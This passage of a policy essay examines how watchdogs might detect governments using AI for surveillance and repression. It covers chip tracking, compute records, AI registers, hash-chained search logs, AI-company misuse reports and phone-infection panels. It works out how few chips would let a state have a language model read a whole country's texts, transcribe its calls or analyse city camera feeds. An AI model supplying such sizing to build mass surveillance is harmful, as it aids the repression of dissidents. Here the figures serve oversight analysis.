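Nvidia's products make Foster's account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use the software so that the US government could audit them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several other measures that governments could introduce in about a year.

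The United States also relies on recipients in China to check identities. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip sales to China if, among other conditions, the recipient runs "rigorous" checks to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The resulting files are in China, where the police could probably obtain them much more easily than a foreign watchdog could.

### How many chips does mass surveillance need?

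Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance platform that Anthropic described, covers about 25 million SIM cards. Suppose a government wanted a language model to read every text message sent from that many cards. The compute it would need each day is roughly

C = 2 × P × T × S

where

- C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a day;
- P is the number of parameters in the model (its weights);
- T is the number of tokens from each SIM card a day, a token being a word or part of one;
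- S is the number of SIM cards.

The formula includes a 2 because the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each input token. The formula leaves out some smaller computations and the computing power needed to generate long replies.

Assume that each SIM card produces 600 tokens of text a day, or roughly 450 English words, and that the model has 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good gaming card. Then

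C = 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 600 × (25 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10²⁰

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assuming it averages only 30% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data, it does 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 86,400, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, FLOP a day. At that rate, the government would need about nine chips to read an entire country's text messages.

A standard AI server holds eight chips, so this is little more than one server. Four B200s would also be about enough. A model with 70 billion parameters, which would probably make fewer mistakes, would need about 80 H100s.

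Over a year, the smaller model would use about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP to read everyone's messages. That is less than 1% of the 10²⁵ FLOP of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The threshold covers only training, so an agency could run a published model on a hundred times as many messages without any of that computation counting toward it.

The real number of chips could be several times higher or lower. If the model processed its instructions again with every short message, the instructions could take more compute than the messages. But the agency could first use a keyword search to discard 90% of messages, and would then need only about one chip. It could also process the day's messages overnight, so it wouldn't need extra chips for busy periods.

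Monitoring telephone calls would take more computing power. If calls averaged five minutes per SIM card per day, counting each call once, they would produce about 2.1 million hours of audio a day. The speed of speech recognition varies a lot with the model, the language and the number of recordings a chip handles at once. The government would need about 870 chips if each transcribed speech 100 times faster than people speak, or about 87 if each did so 1,000 times faster. Reading the transcripts with the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 15 more chips, assuming 1,000 tokens per SIM card per day.

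Video can need even more computing power. Moscow had about 175,000 cameras in 2020. If a model with 8 billion parameters processed one frame per second from each camera, at 250 tokens per frame, it would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP a day, or roughly 2,300 chips. At ten frames per second, it would need roughly 23,000 chips.

| Work | Main assumption | Chips needed | Share of the US rule's limit (about 750 H100s) |
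|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, small model | 8 billion parameters | 9 | 1% |
| Text messages, larger model | 70 billion parameters | 81 | 11% |
| Transcribing calls, fast software | 1,000 times real time | 87 | 12% |
| Transcribing calls, slow software | 100 times real time | 868 | 116% |
| Describing video from 175,000 cameras | One frame per second | 2,333 | 311% |

Records of large workloads could help reveal a government that analysed video from a whole city or country in a central data centre. They would be most useful if it rented the chips abroad, because a foreign cloud company would have the records. They might also reveal the transcription of every call in a country, but a change of software could reduce the computing power needed to well below the limit. They would almost certainly not reveal a government that read everyone's texts on one or two machines of its own.

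Facial recognition is a partial exception to the rule that analyzing video takes a lot of computing power. The software typically reduces each face to a few hundred numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. With 512 numbers per face, comparing one face with those of 15 million people takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, slightly less than the small language model uses to process one token. Finding the faces in the video takes more compute, but a camera or door terminal can do this itself, and terminals like those the Yanqi school ordered can also do the comparison.

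Preventive repression also doesn't require police to watch everyone. Even with the slow software, they would need only three or four chips to transcribe the calls of 100,000 people they already suspected. Thresholds would probably also become less useful over time. Egan and Heim want theirs to follow the most advanced models, which have tended to use more and more compute. Meanwhile, better chips and software reduce the number of chips needed for a given amount of surveillance.

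### Why identity matters more than volume

A bank may use a language model to read customers' messages for signs of fraud. A hospital may use the same model to search patients' notes for missed diagnoses, and a secret police force may use it to search intercepted texts for plans to protest. If each processes 15 billion tokens a day, they all use the same amount of compute. Their chips' activity would also look much the same, since the model does nearly the same arithmetic whatever the words mean.

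Suppose 20,000 customers of a large cloud company each keep about nine chips busy with inference, and ten of those customers are police or security agencies. An investigator who knew only how much compute each customer used could not tell the agencies from the rest. Customer names could narrow the list from 20,000 to ten, provided that all the agencies had signed up openly.

Many agencies would not rent computing power under their own names. A security service could hire a contractor or rent chips through a reseller, and several of the accounts that Anthropic investigated seemed to belong to contractors. ByteDance wasn't necessarily trying to hide in Norway, but Nscale's filings didn't show that it was behind Spring. A watchdog would therefore need the cloud company to record which organisation ultimately receives the results, as well as which company pays the bill.

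Even when records name the right customer, they don't show what the computing power is used for. Microsoft knew that its customer was Israel's defence ministry, but the evidence that the stored files contained Palestinians' phone calls came mainly from journalists' sources. A police force might also use nine chips to translate foreign court documents or search for stolen cars.

Compute records are most useful for testing other evidence, and are much weaker evidence on their own. For example, a leaked plan might describe a system to transcribe every call in a country. The plan would be much more likely to be real if a cloud company's files showed that the interior ministry's supplier began renting 900 chips in the month the system was due to start.

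### Privacy and the danger to dissidents

Critics worry that location checks would help governments spy on chip owners. CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages.

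The second reply is convincing, because a chip's location reveals nothing about the messages it processes. The first is weaker, because the data would not necessarily stay with the companies. Huizenga's version of the act would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of chips and their users and require companies to supply the information.

Records of who uses chips and what they run on them are more sensitive than records of where the chips are. They could show that a newspaper had rented chips the week before it published a leak, or which rights groups had enough compute to examine a police hard drive. A government that wanted to punish the newspaper or the groups could demand the records from a local cloud company. If every country adopted identity checks, police in Russia and China could use them to find people who run AI models outside the state's control.

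Rules could exempt small users such as rights groups, which need little compute. The 8-billion-parameter model could process the 100,000 internal documents in the Geedge leak in about seven hours on one chip, assuming 5,000 tokens per document. Exempting users with fewer than 750 chips would protect nearly all such groups.

A reporting threshold above nine chips would exempt secret police who use nine chips to read text messages. A threshold of five might separate them from smaller users, but it would also force banks, hospitals, universities and many ordinary businesses to report what they were doing. That seems a lot of private information to collect to find a few agencies, especially since an agency could avoid being reported by buying its own server instead of renting one.

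A narrower rule might do less harm. Governments could require cloud companies to identify security agencies and their contractors, however many chips they use, without adding requirements for small private customers. This would still depend on agencies being truthful about who they are, but the records would be much less useful for finding dissidents.

### Smuggled and domestic chips

American records also can't cover chips that the American authorities have lost track of. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million, five or six times what the servers cost in the United States. A buyer in Shenzhen can apparently get one just by asking the right person. C4ADS (2026) traced routes through university purchases and Southeast Asia, and examined the ownership of a company that had imported chips worth $4.6 billion.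 Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips into China.

In another case, smugglers used an Indian pharmaceutical company to move more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia within six months, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Location checks might well have detected an operation this large. But even if the authorities had stopped 99% of the chips, the remaining 80 could have run the larger model on the texts from 25 million SIM cards, assuming each chip was about as fast as an H100.

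Supporters of location checks can reasonably answer that the aim is to stop China from building huge data centres, not to find every server. CSET accepts that nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers move, and sees the checks as a source of leads for inspectors. High black-market prices also suggest that existing controls have some effect. But $3.4 million is not much for a national security service, so the controls probably won't stop a government from reading text messages.

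Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that a location-tracking law doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. It predates CSET's assessment and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, which both suggest that tracking is practical for large commercial data centres. The objection is stronger for chips that pass through several owners or belong to a government that refuses to cooperate.

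Governments can also use Chinese chips, which an American registry wouldn't include. Huizenga's proposal would make the Commerce Department assess foreign competitors every year, and would let it waive the requirements if enough foreign chips without such controls were available and the rules placed an undue burden on American companies. Chinese chips may be slower, but a police force that needed 20 of them instead of nine would still have a small system.

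### Who would hold the records?

CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would prefer a third party certified by BIS to run the servers that check locations, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, might not want to discover that a major customer was smuggling chips.

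This arrangement might work for export controls, because BIS would be both the supervisor and the main user of the data. It suits watchdogs less well, because BIS would have a reason to investigate a missing server in China, but perhaps not a server that a friendly government had bought legally and was using to read its opponents' messages. A watchdog couldn't look up that server in the data unless the law gave it access.

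Publishing the whole registry would solve that problem, but it would also show thieves and hackers where the most valuable chips are, and it could expose the newspapers and rights groups that an exemption for small users was meant to protect. A safer choice would be to publish the number of chips that each government's police, military and intelligence agencies own or rent, while keeping the chips' locations and all private users confidential. The agencies would probably object that even a total reveals too much about what they can do.

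## Disclosure rules, inspection and warnings to targets

Even a complete record of an agency's chips would reveal little about how the agency uses them. A law can instead require the agency to list its AI systems or open its records to an inspector. Other rules can apply to the agency's suppliers, and laboratories can look for victims whether or not anyone complies. The table shows how easily a government that wants to hide repression could defeat each measure.

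| Measure | Who must cooperate | New trace | Could a repressive state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI | Government agencies | A system's name and purpose | Yes |
| Search logs with inspection | Government agencies | Who searched for whom, and why | Yes |
| Reports and warnings from AI companies | AI companies | Use, and sometimes targets | No, but it can switch to a local model |
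| Duties on suppliers | Vendors and exporters | Contracts and audits | No, but it can buy elsewhere |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers and courts | Insiders' accounts | Yes at home, no abroad |
| Regular checks of the same phones | Volunteers and laboratories | A rate of infection | It can punish volunteers at home, but not easily abroad |

### Registers of government AI

The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of "high-risk" AI systems, and public bodies must register there before they use one. But police, migration and border agencies register theirs in a closed section, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, which gives the registration rule as of July 2026. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read that section. Its entries include a system's name and purpose but, unlike public entries, not its instructions for use or a summary of its likely effects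 on people's rights. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that these agencies can leave out.

Much of this will take years to work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the definition of a high-risk system but not the registration rule, so a police force could argue that it has nothing to register yet. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. The amendment also removed a database field in which suppliers explained why they thought a system was not high-risk. National authorities can still ask for the explanation, but readers of the database won't see it.

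The Act doesn't apply to AI that a government uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). France, backed by Italy and Sweden, pushed for an exclusion wide enough to cover AI surveillance in public places when a government invokes national security, according to *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) by CFG, a Brussels think tank. The 2026 amendments didn't change the Act's exclusion.

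The word "exclusively" should limit the exclusion. A force that uses the same software to find burglars and to watch activists can't claim that the software is only for national security. But national and public security are hard to separate in practice, according to the legal website Verfassungsblog. CFG reports that French intelligence, German state police and the EU police agency Europol all use Gotham, a Palantir data platform. An outsider can't tell whether the exclusion covers a particular use of Gotham without knowing what the agency is doing with it, which is what the outsider wanted to learn from the register.

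Watchdogs such as rights groups could pursue a suspicion indirectly by taking it to a national body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body. These bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documents they need. This could work in a country where the body is independent, but a body filled with the government's supporters would pose little threat to the government.

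### What American inventories revealed

US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses under an executive order, a statute and a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to its *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). Even so, Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that law enforcement was the most common use on the department's latest list.

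Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. The news site 404 Media had already revealed the app, as FedScoop notes, but outsiders didn't know whose technology it used. The January 2026 inventory identified the supplier as the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The inventory also disclosed something an agency is unlikely to volunteer: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, MeriTalk reported.

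The inventory is therefore good evidence of what the app can do and that it is used, but it describes the app as a tool for verifying identity. The evidence about targets came from Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), which drew on federal records and reported that agents had used the images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

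The public learned of "Catch and Revoke", the programme to cancel foreign students' visas, from Axios rather than from an inventory. The State Department would not comment on the programme or its use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner. An annual inventory is too slow for a programme that can start cancelling visas within weeks. Unions have since sued over alleged surveillance of non-citizens (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*), and the lawsuit may produce more detail than an inventory would.

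Counting the entries in an AI inventory is a poor way to measure surveillance. DHS listed more than 200 uses of AI in January 2026, almost 40% more than in July 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. But New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* counted 198 in 2024, so the total must have fallen and then recovered. Some of the change may come from how DHS groups its systems. Entries can also be too general to interpret. The federal government lists 70 uses of machine translation, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), and an officer can use translation software to help a stranded traveller or to read activists' messages.

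Agencies also control what stays in their public AI inventories. FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory* reported that the department had removed nine items, including a behavioural analytics system, and didn't explain why when asked. Several looked like duplicates, so the reason may be innocent. FedScoop later reported that DHS had moved some uses to a less sensitive category without always giving a written reason. Watchdogs can spot such changes only if they keep old copies of the inventories.

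These lists are useful mainly in countries where officials expect consequences for leaving something out, because a state that hides torture can easily omit an entry.

### Search logs that an inspector can trust

An inspector looking for abuse needs a log of individual searches, because a register only lists systems. For each search, the log should include the officer's name, the time, the database, the search term, the results, and the warrant number or other legal reason.

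The agency has to hold the log, because the log is itself a list of the people the police are interested in. To stop the agency from quietly changing it, the software can give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where

- eᵢ is the text of entry number i;
- hᵢ is that entry's fingerprint;
- hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry;
- H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes.

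Every evening the agency sends the latest fingerprint to an independent inspector. If an officer later deletes an entry from March, all later fingerprints change and no longer match the inspector's copies. The inspector can therefore detect the deletion without holding the names.

The inspector finds searches made without a warrant by comparing the log with the court's own list of warrants. If officers made 2,000 searches in a month and 1,950 cite a real warrant for the right person, the inspector can ask about the other 50. Some officers may have obtained a warrant by inventing the facts behind it, which a computer can't detect, so the inspector also has to read some case files. If 5% of the 1,950 searches rest on invented facts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

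American reviewers have found abuses in a similar way. Under a law known as Section 702, the government collects foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans who appear in it. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an opinion released in May 2023, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described searches for 133 people arrested during the protests of mid-2020. The FBI was checking whether it held counter-terrorism information on them, but the staff who ran the searches knew of no specific link to terrorism. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers decided only eight of the identifiers used in that search had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify searching for them.

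Few other traces reveal both the use of a system and its targets so directly. But the public learned of the protest searches almost three years after they took place, and the reviewers worked for the same department as the FBI. Inspectors with more independence can still be dismissed. In January 2025, according to CFG, the Trump administration dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees US surveillance programmes, and left it unable to function.

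Logs also need to record more when officers use AI. In an older system, an officer types a name, and an inspector can ask why the officer searched for that person. With a language model, an officer can ask for everyone in two million messages who might join a protest, and an older log would show one search and no names. The log should also record the officer's instructions, the data the model read, the model version and every person named in the answer. If a system runs all day on standing instructions, the inspector should look closely at any change to those instructions.

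The fingerprints can't prove that the log is complete, because an agency could copy the database and search the copy on another machine. An inspector can test for this by taking people whom police have stopped or detained and checking the log for the searches that should have come first. If police turned up at the homes of 30 organisers on the morning of a march and the log has no search for any of them, either an informer gave police the names or somebody searched without logging it, and the inspector can ask police which it was.

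A repressive state can refuse these measures or appoint an inspector who overlooks violations. Logs will probably help most in a democracy where particular officers or agencies are breaking the rules, and they might preserve evidence if the government later becomes more repressive.

### What Citizen Lab researchers want from AI companies

Some governments rely on foreign AI companies that they can't order to keep quiet. In October 2026 Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen responded to Anthropic's September report with *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression, in which governments threaten or silence critics abroad, as a separate category of misuse and to report it in a standard way. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish cases, but each decides what to include, so nobody can compare the cases. A common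 format could give the number of accounts, the countries involved, the confidence of each attribution and whether the company warned anyone.

They also propose that companies look for combinations of warning signs instead of obvious words such as "dissident". The signs are monitoring a community, locating people, profiling their weaknesses and inferring their politics. Each is common on its own, since a marketing firm monitors communities and a journalist may need to find out where a photograph was taken. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and each sign appears in 1% of innocent ones. Flagging accounts for a single sign would produce about 100,000 false alarms. If all four signs appear together in only one innocent account in 100,000, flagging the combination would produce about 100, few enough to investigate. A careful user could divide the four tasks among four accounts, so the method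 would work best if the company can also link accounts that belong to the same user.

Warning targets is more difficult. Apple can warn a phone's owner because the owner is its customer, but someone profiled with Claude may never have used it. Anthropic may have only a name from a prompt, which could be misspelled or shared by thousands of people, and no safe way to reach the right person. An email about state surveillance might also look like a scam, or the state might read it first.

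Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they understand. If a Chinese security bureau asks for the route of a march in Vancouver, the company could tell the organisers that somebody is profiling participants. A company could also give names privately to a laboratory or rights group that knows the community and can find the people named, although privacy law may restrict this.

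A vague warning can also do harm. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the researchers found in earlier interviews that digital threats make exiles afraid and isolated and lead some to give up activism. Telling thousands of people that a foreign government may be watching them could have much the same effect. A good warning would include what the operation was looking for, when it took place, and whom to contact for help.

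The last proposal is for companies to preserve detailed records of each incident, including how they identified the people responsible, as evidence for later lawsuits and criminal investigations. What they may keep depends on local law and remains disputed, according to the summary's Chinese version, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026). The records would contain victims' personal details, so a company should probably keep them only for accounts it has banned. It should probably also send cryptographic fingerprints of the records to an outside body, so that a court can check whether the records have been changed.

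Even well-preserved evidence may not lead to a conviction. Anstis and Michaelsen argue in Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) that state immunity, the territorial limits of courts and governments' political interests all protect perpetrators. Contractors and spyware firms are easier to pursue in court than foreign ministries.

None of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI had publicly responded to the proposals by 8 November, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*. The proposals would not affect an agency that uses a local model. But only a handful of companies need to agree to them, and the governments under investigation can't veto them.

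### Duties on suppliers and exporters

Governments that license exports could ask suppliers for more than the product type and destination, which is roughly what the EU's public reports contain. A licence could require the supplier to install a search log, name the agency that will use the system and report each year how many people the agency has searched for. If the customer needs updates, repairs or a renewed licence after the sale, the supplier can make them conditional on an audit.

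Customers can switch suppliers, however. Pakistan replaced Sandvine with Geedge, a Chinese company, as the supplier of its national firewall, and Geedge is unlikely to demand an audit to protect Pakistani journalists. Strict rules for Western suppliers could therefore leave watchdogs with fewer records if business moves to companies that publish less. The rules would still stop Western companies from helping with repression, which some people will consider reason enough to have them.

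A powerful customer can also punish a supplier for setting conditions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to CFG, the government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked the label. A smaller company might have given in. If the law had set the same conditions for every supplier, the Pentagon would have had less reason to single one out.

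### Protecting people who talk

If software let an agency cut its staff from 10,000 to 100, each remaining employee would have to be about a hundred times as likely to leak for the risk of exposure to stay the same. A whistleblower law is unlikely to achieve that, and a state that punishes leaks with life imprisonment or death, as Myanmar does, won't pass such a law.

Whistleblower protection could make more difference to people who work for suppliers. Engineers at Microsoft or a European spyware firm can know a lot about a foreign agency's system, and they live in countries whose courts might protect them. EU law already protects employees who report certain breaches of EU rules, including the AI Act. An engineer who reported that her company had sold police an unregistered system could probably rely on this law once the registration rules fully apply. She would have much less protection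 if the system were used for national security, because the AI Act wouldn't apply and the documents might be classified.

A better law would let such people take classified evidence to an independent inspector cleared to read it. It would also cover contractors, and foreign employees who might lose their visas along with their jobs.

### Checking the same phones regularly

Laboratories mostly examine phones whose owners have received a warning or noticed something odd. These examinations find infections, but they can't show what share of people at risk are infected. A laboratory could instead recruit a fixed panel of people at risk, such as journalists, lawyers and student organisers, and check their phones every month whether or not anything seems wrong. It should choose them at random from membership lists so that the panel doesn't fill up with people who already suspect an infection.

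Suppose a panel has 400 members and the laboratory finds 12 infected phones in a year, or 3%. Allowing for chance, the rate among similar people is probably between about 1.7% and 5.2%. If the laboratory detects only 60% of infections, the best estimate of the actual infection rate is 5%. If the laboratory found 24 infected phones the following year, that would be fairly good evidence of an increase. In a panel of 200, the same rise from 3% to 6% could easily be chance.

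A panel also makes clean results useful. One clean phone is weak evidence, but if all 400 were clean for a year, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%, even with the same 60% detection rate. Monthly checks should improve detection, since they can save log entries before the phone deletes them. The laboratory could ask members with recent Android phones to turn on Intrusion Logging from the start.

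Taking part would change people's behaviour. Members would probably update their phones more often and click on fewer strange links, so after a year or two they would be safer than their colleagues and the measured rate would be too low. Replacing a quarter of the panel each year would help, and the laboratory could compare new members with old ones to estimate the effect.

The panel's membership list would be valuable to the agencies the panel is meant to detect, so the laboratory should keep it offline and publish only totals. In some countries, recruiting anyone would be too dangerous. Exiles are a safer group to start with, since the government they fled can't easily forbid a laboratory in Berlin or Toronto to examine their phones. But the infection rate among exiles' phones wouldn't apply to people still in the country, whom police can watch without infecting their phones.
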